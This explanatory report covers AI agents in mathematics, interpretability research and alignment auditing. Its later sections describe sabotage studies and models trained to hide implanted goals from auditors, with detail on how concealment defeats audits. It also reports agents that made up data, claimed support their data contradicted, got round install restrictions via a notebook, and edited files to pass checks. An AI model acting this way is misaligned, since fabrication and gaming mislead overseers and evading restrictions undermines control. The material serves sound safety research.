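Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping x₁ changes f by 0.2, but only when x₂ is 1, which is half the time, so its influence is 0.04/2 = 0.02. Under the conjecture, if the polynomial has degree d and variance v, some bit has an influence of at least a fixed power of v/d, however many bits there are.

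After a quantum computer makes T reads, the probability that it answers "yes" is a polynomial of this kind, with a degree of at most 2T. An ordinary computer can therefore imitate it by repeatedly reading the most influential bit and putting that bit's value into the polynomial. Once no influential bit remains, the polynomial must be nearly constant, so the ordinary computer can estimate the probability of a "yes". The number of reads it needs grows only as a fixed power of T.

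PSI (Physical Superintelligence) is a start-up with its own research system. The system ran several instances of an unreleased Anthropic model on this problem and had a complete proof on the third day. Lean accepted the proof. PSI then set the system to work on related problems, and while working on them it improved the result twice.

There is little evidence that a long agent run solved what a single prompt could not. The two companies used different models. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, assumes that OpenAI had tried the conjecture, but he doesn't know whether it had or how much PSI's scaffold contributed. The methods may also differ less than they seem to. An agent that starts from one prompt can still work for hours, and Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, complains that OpenAI has not explained whether its model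 wrote each proof in one go or revised it repeatedly.

The human experts Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan then worked through PSI's proof. They were well prepared because they had proved a special case of the conjecture's prediction in August. They sent PSI comments and wrote a shorter exposition for other specialists. When Aaronson announced the proof, he had not yet understood it, but he trusted it because Lean had accepted it and these experts had understood it.

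People misread the theorem even though Lean had checked its proof. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos told his followers on X that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead. Aaronson correctly replied that the theorem rules out one kind of speed-up that most researchers already doubted, and doesn't affect Shor's algorithm or simulations of quantum chemistry.

### The work of reading the proofs

Few of the October proofs had such well-prepared readers. The day after the release, Aaronson wrote that apparently almost none of them had yet been understood by anyone. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards the Unique Games Conjecture for much of her career. She found the paper so badly written that it was "impossible to read it without AI help". It cited irrelevant work and relied on earlier results without explaining why known obstacles did not apply. She asked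 OpenAI's Astra model what one central component was supposed to do, and it combined claims from all over the paper to answer. She still expects mathematicians to learn a lot from the proof, and can imagine a future in which people with creative ideas use AI to test and develop them.

By November, Aaronson was "fatigued" by the supply of solutions and wondered when, if ever, mathematicians would have time to digest them. Understanding the solutions matters for future research as well as for mathematicians' satisfaction. A mathematician who understands a proof can reuse its ideas on another problem, whereas a certificate establishes only that the theorem is true. AI models may be able to reuse the ideas, but then people would depend on the models for the next step as well.

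Some mathematicians object to the release itself. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM (2026)) called it "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Aaronson considers this position untenable, because anyone may try to solve an open problem, but he wants the profession to press AI companies to behave better. OpenAI had consulted AGMAI, an independent and unpaid advisory group that includes Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten. OpenAI has also promised to fund workshops on understanding the results.

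Faster formalisation could add to the backlog. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) is optimistic about AI but warns that a rush to translate everything into Lean would probably do lasting damage if done badly. This could happen, for example, if later proofs build on the 5,600 lines of unchecked definitions behind Axiom's theorem.

### Which parts of other sciences have a cheap check

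A cheap check makes an unreliable agent much more useful. Suppose each attempt costs a, each check costs c, and a share q of attempts succeed. If every attempt needs a check, then:

cost per confirmed result = (a + c) / q

If each attempt costs $500 and one in ten succeeds, each result costs about $5,000 when checking is nearly free. If an expert has to spend $5,000 worth of time checking each attempt, the cost rises to $55,000. Cheap checking can also help in training, because a developer can let a model attempt huge numbers of problems and reward the proofs that pass. Marcus suggests that OpenAI's success may come from this sort of training and may not carry over to other fields. OpenAI has published too little about its method to settle the question.

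Empirical research has cheap checks for some of its parts:

| Part of a project | Cheap check | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations | Rerun the code on the same data | Whether the analysis suits the question |
| Predictions | Score them on held-out data | Whether new cases will resemble the held-out ones |
| A proposed drug or material | Simulate it, where a good simulator exists | Whether it works, which takes a slow laboratory test |
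| A causal explanation | Usually none | Which other explanations a new experiment can rule out |

Robin and a scientist calculated conflicting estimates of ripasudil's effect from the same data, which shows how little the first row covers. Rerunning either analysis would confirm its arithmetic but not its choice of which cells to discard. In mathematics, an expert can compare a formal statement with the intended one by reading definitions. The corresponding question in biology is whether glowing beads in a dish are a good stand-in for a patient's eye, which reading can't settle.

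Mathematics had another advantage in October because people had already posed the 4,000 problems. The agents in the shadow evaluation also received their questions from people, but had to decide which experiments would answer them and how much evidence was enough. A proof that passes a proof checker needs no further evidence. Experiments on AI models fall somewhere in between, since they are often quick to repeat but still need interpretation.

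## Agents that run interpretability experiments on AI models

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a neural network and why it produces its outputs. People design the training procedure but do not specify what the model learns from it (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tan, 2025) calls the field "a dream problem for research agents". One reason is that a researcher can test many claims by disabling part of the model and measuring what changes. It is much harder to tell whether an explanation based on those experiments is right.

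### Neurons, heads, circuits and features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these lists. The numbers a model computes while processing a text are its activations. They change with the text, whereas the weights stay fixed after training.

A typical layer contains attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to the current one, and neurons, which are grouped into blocks called MLPs. Each neuron computes a single number from one token's list, and that number is high when the pattern the neuron responds to is present. A circuit is a group of heads, neurons or whole MLPs that together do one job, such as predicting which name should come next.

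Some neurons seem to respond to unrelated things. A famous one in an early image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore often train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few "features" from a very long list:

activations ≈ constant + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Each d is the fixed direction of one feature, written as a list of numbers, and each z is the strength of that feature in the current text. Nearly all the z values are zero at any moment. Many features match a recognisable concept, such as Portuguese text. Researchers can steer the model by adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations while the model is writing. Steering with the Portuguese feature may make the model start to answer in Portuguese.

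### From labelling neurons to choosing experiments

In 2023 Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2, a much smaller model. GPT-4 read passages that strongly activated a neuron and wrote a short description of what activated it. It then used the description to predict the neuron's activations on other text, and the researchers scored the description by how well the predictions matched the actual activations. Most descriptions scored poorly. GPT-4 did not choose which experiments to run.

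MAIA, an agent that Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues at MIT presented in 2024, chooses its own experiments. It mainly studies neurons in image models, and it can generate or edit pictures to test an idea. For example, if a neuron responds to photos of dogs in bow ties, MAIA can remove the tie and measure the response again.

Three of MAIA's developers also worked on a similar agent for language models, which Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built on Claude Opus 4.1. People give it a circuit that other researchers have already located and 20 prompts that use the circuit. The agent then studies one component at a time:

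1. It reads the results of the previous experiments. In the first round these are standard measurements on ten of the prompts.
2. It writes three to five hypotheses about what the component does.
3. It chooses the next experiments and gives a reason for each. It can write new prompts for them.
4. When the evidence seems sufficient, it stops and writes a final description.

Afterwards, Claude sorts the components into groups with similar descriptions.

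The agent has three main tools. Attention patterns show which earlier tokens an attention head draws on. The logit lens converts a component's output directly into predictions for the next token, skipping the model's remaining layers. Activation patching replaces a component's output with its output from a different prompt and measures how the model's answer changes. Only patching tests whether the component affects the answer, so the agent's instructions require it.

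### A patching experiment, step by step

The best-known test sentence in this field is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary". Suppose an agent suspects that one head in GPT-2 copies the recipient's name to the end of the sentence. It could test this as follows, with made-up numbers:

1. It runs the original sentence and subtracts the model's score for "John" from its score for "Mary". The difference is 3.0, which makes "Mary" about 20 times as likely as "John".
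2. It runs a counterfactual sentence that ends "Mary gave a drink to", so that "John" is now correct. The difference is −3.0. The agent saves the head's output at the last word.
3. It runs the original sentence again, but replaces the head's output at the last word with the saved one. The difference falls to 1.5.

The normalised effect is the share of the distance between the two sentences that the patch covers:

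effect = (original − patched) / (original − counterfactual) = (3.0 − 1.5) / (3.0 − (−3.0)) = 0.25

An effect of 1 would mean that this head alone had switched the answer completely. A quarter is a lot for one head out of the 144 in the smallest GPT-2. A negative effect would mean that the head had been holding back the right answer, and the published circuit for this task does include heads like that. An effect of 0 is ambiguous. The head may do nothing here, or it may produce the same output for both sentences, in which case the agent needs a different counterfactual. (Haklay and colleagues' tool reports raw changes in probability. Normalising makes it easier to compare prompts.)

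In an example run on a real head of this kind, the agent checked whether the head also worked with the phrase "talked to", with three people in the scene, and with companies instead of people. It concluded that the head finds the person who is not acting and promotes that person's name, which is close to the published account. It also wrote that this specialisation "makes evolutionary sense", but none of its experiments had tested this claim.

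### The test on six published circuits

Haklay and colleagues ran the agent on six circuits that human researchers had already explained, covering tasks such as completing acronyms and remembering which object is in which box. Another model, GPT-5, judged whether each of the agent's descriptions matched the published one. Over three runs per circuit, the agent made 6,382 tool calls, or about 14 for each component it analysed.

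The agent's descriptions often matched the published ones, but it did no better overall than a much simpler baseline. In the baseline, the same Claude model received a fixed set of results from the same tools and wrote its description in a single pass.

Haklay and colleagues argue, for several reasons, that the test is a poor way to judge whether choosing experiments is worth the computing time. One reason is that the human answers are sometimes doubtful. An earlier paper had called one head a "previous-token head", one that draws on the word just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this, so the researchers checked 150 passages of ordinary text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that rejected the label would lose marks for a reasonable answer.

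Claude had also memorised at least one of the papers. When the researchers asked it about the Mary-and-John circuit without tools, it listed many of the heads by number along with their roles. The memorisation would have been easy to miss, because Claude never mentioned recognising the task during its analysis and most of its descriptions used different terms from the paper's. On the task about objects in boxes, Claude said it did not know the published circuit but still guessed roughly how it worked. Few such tasks have been studied, and a model that understands the task can often guess what kinds of parts a circuit would need.

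The researchers mixed Claude's experimental results with scrambled ones to test how much it relied on memory. Accuracy on the Mary-and-John task barely changed until the scrambled share passed about 70%, then fell sharply. Claude was therefore using the evidence, because scrambling would not have lowered its accuracy if it had relied only on memory. Its steady accuracy at lower levels of scrambling could come from memory or from patterns still visible in the data.

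Other researchers report a benefit from repeated experiments. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) had an agent write a one-shot label for a feature and then refine it over up to four rounds. A refined label ranked first for 64% to 83% of features, depending on the model. This is weak evidence of a benefit, because with four refined labels competing against one original, a refined label would rank first 80% of the time by chance. Their examples are more persuasive. In one, a label described a feature as expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting, but the agent's further tests showed that the feature responded to informal French.

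### Checking explanations by swapping parts

Haklay and colleagues propose a check that doesn't require a human answer for comparison. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging them should hardly affect the model. For each pair of heads, they swapped the weights that determine which tokens each head attends to, and separately the weights that determine what it copies from them. They define the distance between two heads as the average change these two swaps cause in the model's next-word predictions.

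A good grouping puts heads close to others in their own group and far from the rest. If a is a head's average distance to its own group and b its average distance to the nearest other group, its score is:

score = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Scores run from −1 to 1. On the five tasks where the researchers tried this, random groupings averaged between −0.28 and −0.18, the agent's groupings averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, and the human experts' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21. The agent therefore did better than chance but usually worse than the experts. Its best run on the acronym task scored 0.30, against 0.16 for the experts.

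The check can help a researcher choose the best of several runs. It doesn't measure whether the agent has described a group correctly, because it uses only the grouping. An agent could group the heads correctly, explain them all incorrectly and still get a high score.

### Circuits with known answers

Another way to avoid memorisation is to use circuits that nobody has written about. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) uses 84 small models that other researchers had trained to carry out simple known programs, such as counting or sorting. The programs show what each of the 163 components should do, so there is a correct answer to compare with.

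The agent observes a component, proposes a hypothesis and tests it by intervening on the component, with up to three attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best at sorting components into five broad roles, with 79% correct, compared with 44% for always guessing the most common role. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best at identifying the circuit's overall task, with 83% correct. The detailed descriptions of components were weaker, with a best average score of 0.59 out of 1.

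The stronger models usually proposed hypotheses that fitted their observations, but they had more trouble testing them. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but only 52% of its code ran without an error. Claude's code ran 93% of the time, but its tests often missed part of the hypothesis.

Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code without prescribing a procedure. It identified the overall task as often as their own agent did, but it intervened on the model in only 15 cases. In 12 it only observed the model, and in the other four it inferred the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the model. Those four answers could be right about the task without being reliable evidence about the circuit.

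This matters more in a model trained in the ordinary way, where a component can look important without affecting the answer. The researchers tested their agent on a ten-part circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B. Claude explained eight parts correctly and the other two partly. Gemini, which had led the benchmark on overall tasks, got seven of the ten wrong, often because it treated a suggestive logit-lens reading as proof that a component mattered. One circuit is too little evidence to rank the models, but it shows that a high benchmark score doesn't guarantee sound causal reasoning elsewhere.

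### Finding one feature among 131,072

In the circuit studies, people told the agent which components to explain. Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, tested whether agents can find the right part themselves. Each of 20 tasks names a concept, such as Portuguese, cats or reports of medical symptoms, and the agent has to find the feature that best represents it among the 131,072 at one layer of Google's Gemma-2-9B. The agent writes its own test sentences, sees which features they activate and submits one feature. The researchers compare it with a reference feature that experts picked, using three scores:

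- Rank measures how prominent the feature is when the model reads about the concept. If the expert's feature has an average position of r and the agent's has s, the score is 100 × 2r / (r + s). An expert feature in 10th place and an agent's in 30th give a score of 50.
- Selectivity measures whether the feature responds more to texts that express the concept than to similar texts that don't, such as an English article about Portuguese. Chance scores 0 and perfect separation scores 100.
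- Steering measures how much more of the concept appears in the model's writing when the researchers amplify the feature, compared with the better of no change and a random change. GPT-4o judges this on a scale from 0 to 4, which the researchers convert to 100.

| Score | Best of ten agents | Expert's feature |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 75.35 (Claude Opus 5) | 100 by definition |
| Selectivity | 92.91 (Kimi K3) | 98.92 |
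| Steering | 31.47 (Grok 4.6) | 57.75 |
| Average of the three | 65.82 (Kimi K3) | 85.56 |

The top three agents' average scores were within a point of each other, which is less than the variation between runs. All ten agents scored well below the experts on steering, and Tan and colleagues conclude that agents struggle to find features that change what a model does. But the agents could only measure activations before they submitted, not try steering, and some of the expert features came from a public list of features meant for steering. Agents with a steering tool might close much of the gap.

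The average can also hide a useful result. GPT-5.6 Sol found a Portuguese feature that separated the test texts perfectly and steered the model slightly better than the expert's feature did. It scored only 64.2 overall because the feature was weak compared with others in the model, which hardly matters for steering.

In the logs, agents also had a more basic problem: they sometimes misread their own evidence. When Claude Opus 5 was looking for a feature that detects cats, it noticed that a promising candidate responded even more strongly to "Copycat killer" than to sentences about cats, realised that the feature was detecting the letters, and rejected it. On the Portuguese task, the same agent wrote sensible comparison sentences but chose a feature that scored higher on the English version (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81). GLM-5.2 picked a "symptom" feature that responded strongly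 to a medical history with no symptoms in it, and described the response as negligible in its report. More searching would not have fixed these mistakes. Opus 5 tested 80 features per task on average and Kimi K3 tested 32, but their overall scores were almost the same.

### Experimenter agents at Goodfire

Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, has used agents like these in its daily work. Its *You and Your Research Agent* describes what the company learned in 2025 from using its agent Scribe. This is the company's own account, with selected examples and no figures for how often Scribe succeeds.

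Goodfire distinguishes developer agents, which produce working software, from experimenter agents, which have to produce a valid conclusion. Its main advice is to give experimenter agents a notebook, a document that runs code in small blocks and shows the results underneath. The agent can load a large model once and keep it in memory, so after a small mistake it can rerun one block instead of starting over. The notebook also keeps the code, plots and notes together for the person who checks the work.

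In one early trial, Scribe received a model trained on DNA, a sparse autoencoder and the genome of the bacterium *E. coli*, and was told to look for interesting features. It found one that responds to the genes for ribosomal RNA, a component of the cell's protein-making machinery. Goodfire's researchers had already reported this feature, so the trial shows that Scribe can find a feature worth reporting, but not that it can find a new one.

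Goodfire says its agents are biased towards optimism. When a download failed, one agent made up data showing the expected trend. Others described a mediocre score as a "meaningful signal" or accepted a suspicious 100% accuracy that came from a bug. Goodfire uses a second agent as a critic, sometimes while the experiment is still running. It also warns that agents can get around security settings through a notebook. Agents that were not allowed to install software through the normal command line found that they could install it through the notebook.

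Goodfire often runs several agents on the same question, because they tend to try different approaches and agreement between them is some evidence for a result. Together, the agents run more experiments than people have time to check, and Goodfire considers human checking the main bottleneck.

### Rerunning the experiments

In *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues tried to automate some of that checking. Their evaluator, MechEvalAgent, reads a project's plan and report, reruns its code, tries to reproduce the results and tests whether the findings carry over to new data or another model. They applied it to 30 interpretability projects: ten replications and ten open-ended studies by an agent built on Scribe, and ten projects by people.

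More than 90% of the projects failed at least one check on reproducibility, and 80% failed at least one on coherence, which covers whether the evidence supports the claims. These figures make the work look worse than it was, because a missing software package could count as a failure and a project failed a check if any one of three evaluator runs marked it as failing.

Some failures were serious. In a study of the Mary-and-John task, the agent tested its proposed circuit alone and measured −4.2% of the full model's performance, meaning the circuit slightly favored the wrong name. The agent still reported that the results strongly supported the hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suspect it was repeating the published paper's conclusion. In another study, disabling the agent's circuit did less damage than disabling randomly chosen components.

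The evaluator found 67 of the 87 problems that human experts had found, plus 51 that they had missed. The 20 it missed included a figure that the report presented as an average over several tasks when it came from one. The evaluator agreed with the experts on more than 80% of checks when it could run the code, but on only about 45% when it could not. This drop is a good reason to rerun experiments, even though the experts were three of the paper's authors and only one of them examined each project.

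The evaluator needs supervision too. In early runs it sometimes edited a project's files to make the project pass, although its instructions forbade this, so the researchers restricted its access to the files. Chenhao Tan, who worked on the project, acknowledged in the 2025 talk that nobody yet knows how to evaluate such an evaluator.

### Are neural networks easier to understand than researchers thought?

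How much agents can achieve here also depends on how tangled the networks are. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who worked on OpenAI's neuron-labelling project and is now at Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they are much less tangled than most of the field believes. Researchers usually explain neurons that respond to unrelated things by superposition, in which a network with too few neurons packs several concepts into each one. Cammarata thinks they misread the evidence for this. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) explains that the neuron for cats and cars, for example, was responding to a V shape that both share.

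Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of that early image model were easy to interpret. According to Cammarata, 99–100% of them are easy to interpret in a model with the same size and training data but with later, ordinary design improvements. He estimates that about 90% of neurons in language models have one main function, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. He calls all this a working hypothesis.

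If he is right, agents could study a model's own neurons and run huge numbers of experiments on them, without first training a sparse autoencoder that might distort the results. Goodfire has started to do this. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used agents to write descriptions of neurons in a language model and found that the descriptions help to predict when the neurons are active. When they kept only the most active 7.8% of neurons in the parts of the model they tested, the model's prediction error rose by just 2.9%.

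That figure comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) covers 23 open models and allows the same 2.9% rise in error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model down to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has so many more neurons that it still needed about 20 times as many for each token. An agent trying to explain a single prediction would therefore have more neurons to account for in a larger model, even if every neuron were clear.

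Other researchers were sceptical for broader reasons. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch and said it does not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. There is no agreed way to measure such a percentage, but Hilton's point is compatible with Cammarata's, because a neuron can have a clear function even if nobody can explain how it works with millions of others.

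Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards problems where it could measure whether interpretability helped. On that view, the number of neurons an agent can label matters less than what people can do with the labels.

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in the same direction. It used to focus mainly on fully understanding how models work, and now gives more weight to research that could improve safety within 18 months (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 3 December 2026). The team wants to detect misaligned behaviour that a model does not mention in its written reasoning, which auditing agents also look for, and to find the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing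 it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so its written reasoning reveals less about how it reached an answer. The team still does basic research on how models think, and Lindsey presents the change as a response to present needs, not as a verdict on whether full understanding is possible.

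## Agents that audit AI models for hidden behaviour

An alignment audit is a search for unwanted behaviour or goals in an AI model, usually before its developer releases it. People used to do this by hand, but developers now release more models, and each has more abilities to check. Agents now do much of the searching. They hold hundreds or thousands of conversations with the target model (the model under study), and some also use interpretability tools such as sparse autoencoders. Researchers need models with known problems to find out how often an agent would catch a real one.

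### The auditing game

In an auditing game, one team trains a flaw into a model, and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is. The first team knows the right answer, so it can score the others. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game with a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku whose hidden goal was to get high scores from a reward model, a second AI model that rates a chatbot's answers during training.

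The red team, which built the flawed model, invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. The team taught the model about all 52 and trained it to exploit 47. The model also exploited the other five, which is good evidence that it had learned a general goal and not just 47 separate habits. The red team also trained the model never to admit having this goal.

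Four teams investigated the model. To win, a team had to explain that the model was exploiting errors in reward models, and list the errors. Three teams won after finding the small part of the training data that described the errors. The fourth had no access to the training data and failed. One researcher on the best team found the data in 90 minutes with a sparse autoencoder, but Anthropic later discovered that an ordinary search for texts about unintended AI behaviour worked just as well. A real model's training data may not contain a document that explains what is wrong with the model.

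Human auditors can't repeat an auditing game, because they know the answer after the first time. New teams differ in skill, and there are too few experts to recruit dozens of teams for every tool researchers want to compare. An agent keeps no memory of earlier games unless its scaffold supplies one, so researchers can run it many times from the same starting point, with and without a tool, and compare the results.

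### Anthropic's three agents

In July 2025 Anthropic described three auditing agents and tested each on models with implanted flaws.

The investigator played the game above, using chat, a search tool for the training data and interpretability tools. It won 13% of the time under realistic conditions. Its main weakness was fixating on early hypotheses. One agent, for example, noticed that the model recommended bottled water too often. An agent that investigates only this habit for the rest of its run won't discover what it has in common with the model's habit of putting chocolate in recipes.

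Anthropic then ran many investigators in parallel and had an outer agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Pooling helps because different runs get stuck on different clues, and the common cause is easier to see when the clues are together. It also gives the system more chances to succeed: with just four independent runs, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.87⁴, or about 43%. Anthropic pooled many runs and did no better, so the runs probably share some mistakes, or the outer agent sometimes overlooks the right answer. Both success rates may also be somewhat too high, because Anthropic developed the agent on the same game.

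The second agent builds evaluations. It receives a description of a behaviour, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and writes a test that measures how often a model shows it. In 88% of runs, the test distinguished a model with the implanted behaviour from one without it. Most failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours.

The red-teaming agent receives no description of the flaw. It holds hundreds of conversations in parallel and looks for anything worrying. It found 7 of 10 implanted behaviours but also produced many other suspicious transcripts that a person had to read. Anthropic used it on Claude 4 before release, and it found behaviours that nobody had implanted, including a state the company called "spiritual bliss".

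### AuditBench

These tests covered only a few flawed models. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 for *AuditBench*. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, trained to act as a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4 with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in almost every conversation. Others need a trigger. One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. Another is sceptical of AI regulation only when discussing specific laws.

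The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways. One version of the model was trained on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other was trained on 40,000 made-up documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. Many of the models disclosed the behaviour when asked. Sheshadri and colleagues reported that models trained on conversations did so on about 9% of test prompts, compared with 51% for those trained on documents.

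A model that reveals its hidden behaviour when asked is too easy to audit, so the researchers trained the models not to reveal it. They used automated attacks to elicit answers that revealed the behaviour, and a language model rewrote those answers to remove the revealing parts. The milder version of this training taught the target model to imitate the rewritten answers, and the stricter version, called KTO, also taught it to avoid the originals. Combining each of the 14 behaviours with two methods of implanting and two of concealment produced 56 models.

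The auditing agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another model checked whether any of them was right. The agent could always chat with the target model, and the researchers added one tool at a time. It audited every target model 16 times with each set of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | What it does | Success rate |
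|---|---|---|
| None | The agent only sends messages and instructions | 35.5% |
| Text completion, scaffolded | The target continues plain text outside any conversation | 58.0% |
| User sampling, scaffolded | The target writes the user's next message instead of its own reply | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, scaffolded | The target continues an answer whose first words someone else wrote | 51.6% |
| The same three, unscaffolded | The agent writes each prompt itself | 34.5–35.0% |
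| Petri summaries | The agent reads reports on 50 simulated scenarios | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The tool shifts the target's activations towards honest answers | 22.3% |

In the scaffolded versions, a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, runs them all on the target and returns the results together. Ten guesses is a generous allowance, since an agent can be wrong nine times and still succeed. Every model in the benchmark has a flaw, so the success rates don't measure how often the agent would report a flaw in a model that has none.

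The target model's training affected the agent's success as much as the choice of tool did. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents and given the milder concealment training. On models trained on conversations and given the stricter concealment training, it succeeded 22.2% of the time, and no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

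Scaffolded text completion's overall rate of 58.0% hides a large difference between groups of models. It reached 86.6% and 82.6% on the two groups trained on documents, which implies only about 31% on the models trained on conversations. This may be because a model that has just been trained on 40,000 documents about its own behaviour produces more text like them. A real flaw may not leave such an obvious trace.

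### Why good tools often failed to help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent, by having a model judge whether the tools' output contained evidence of the hidden behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but didn't improve the agent's results, a mismatch the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

One cause was that the agent hardly used the tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered unscaffolded text completion, the agent never called it. When it could prefill the target's answer, it often chose words that the target would probably have written anyway. The scaffolded versions helped because a single call produced many varied prompts.

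Other tools misled the agent. Honesty steering made targets falsely admit to misbehaviour, which the agent wasted time investigating. When the agent read Petri's summaries, it questioned the target only about a third as often. In half of those runs, it tested ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that had little to do with the implanted behaviours.

The agent also failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. One target model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. A sparse autoencoder showed active features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for hard-coding. Some agents in SAEScientist-Bench similarly misread results they had collected themselves.

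Tools that read the target's internals also produced raw output that was too long and noisy for the agent, so the researchers had to filter it heavily. A conversation-based tool, by contrast, returns readable text, and the agent can follow up a suspicious answer with another question. The five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by nearly four percentage points on the models with stricter concealment training.

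User sampling, in which the target writes a user's message, gave the best example of this. The target that favours Anthropic researchers often wrote messages from someone who worked at Anthropic. The agent then varied the user's employer and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. None of the internal tools helped the agent find this behaviour.

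The comparison is somewhat unfair to the internal tools. Three of the five always analysed the same 50 general prompts, while the scaffolded tools accepted hints from the agent and wrote new prompts. A behaviour that appears only in discussions of a particular law might leave little trace in answers to general questions. A stronger agent that could choose its own prompts for a sparse autoencoder might therefore learn more from it.

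In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) combined the two approaches by changing the target's weights so that it would answer questions about itself. They implanted known behaviours in hundreds of models and trained one small add-on that made all of them describe what they had learned. The AuditBench agent succeeded 59% of the time with this add-on and 53% with the next-best tool. Both figures predate corrections that Sheshadri and colleagues made to some of their models. The add-on also produces false alarms, making models with no implanted behaviour report one. On a copy of the model from the original auditing game, the add-on revealed 16 of the 52 behaviours but never the goal behind them.

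### Petri

Most of these tests begin with a specific flaw. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, covers many kinds of misbehaviour at once. An audit works like this:

1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description of a situation to test. For example, the target might work in a company's email system and learn that the company plans to replace it.
2. An auditor agent plans the scenario and plays everyone in it except the target. It writes the users' messages, invents tools and makes up the results when the target calls them.
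3. The auditor reacts to what the target does. It can also rewind the conversation and try something else.
4. A judge model scores the transcript for deception, sycophancy and other traits, and people read the most worrying ones.

In the first trial, Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 seed instructions. Several models tried to report wrongdoing to outsiders when they had powerful tools and permission to act independently. Some did so even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suggests that these models were following a familiar kind of story more than weighing the harm. If so, an auditor that writes a dramatic scenario may partly create the behaviour it finds.

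Petri's scores are useful mainly for comparing models on the same scenarios. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) explains that their absolute size depends on how many scenarios invite bad behaviour. Adding easy scenarios would lower every model's average. Anthropic has used Petri on each Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and some researchers use its scores as a target when developing training methods. In 2026 Anthropic handed the tool to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that people outside the company would have more reason to trust the results.

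Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's own version of this process with another auditing game. They trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, for instance by deleting data, and added two harmless models. The agent produced about 2,100 transcripts per model. A human auditor then had two hours to study its reports and transcripts, and classified all five models correctly, which random guessing would do one time in 32.

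The agent's summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Individual transcripts contained clear evidence against the other two, but the averages obscured it. For example, if 20 of 2,100 transcripts score 10 for sabotage instead of 2, the average rises by only about 0.08 points (20 × 8 / 2,100). The human auditor caught the other two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

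This was harder than a normal audit in one way, because the harmless models also behaved worse than the versions of Claude that Anthropic releases. Compared with a released model, all three saboteurs would have stood out in the agent's scores. But it was easier in a more important way, because the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide from an audit.

### Gram

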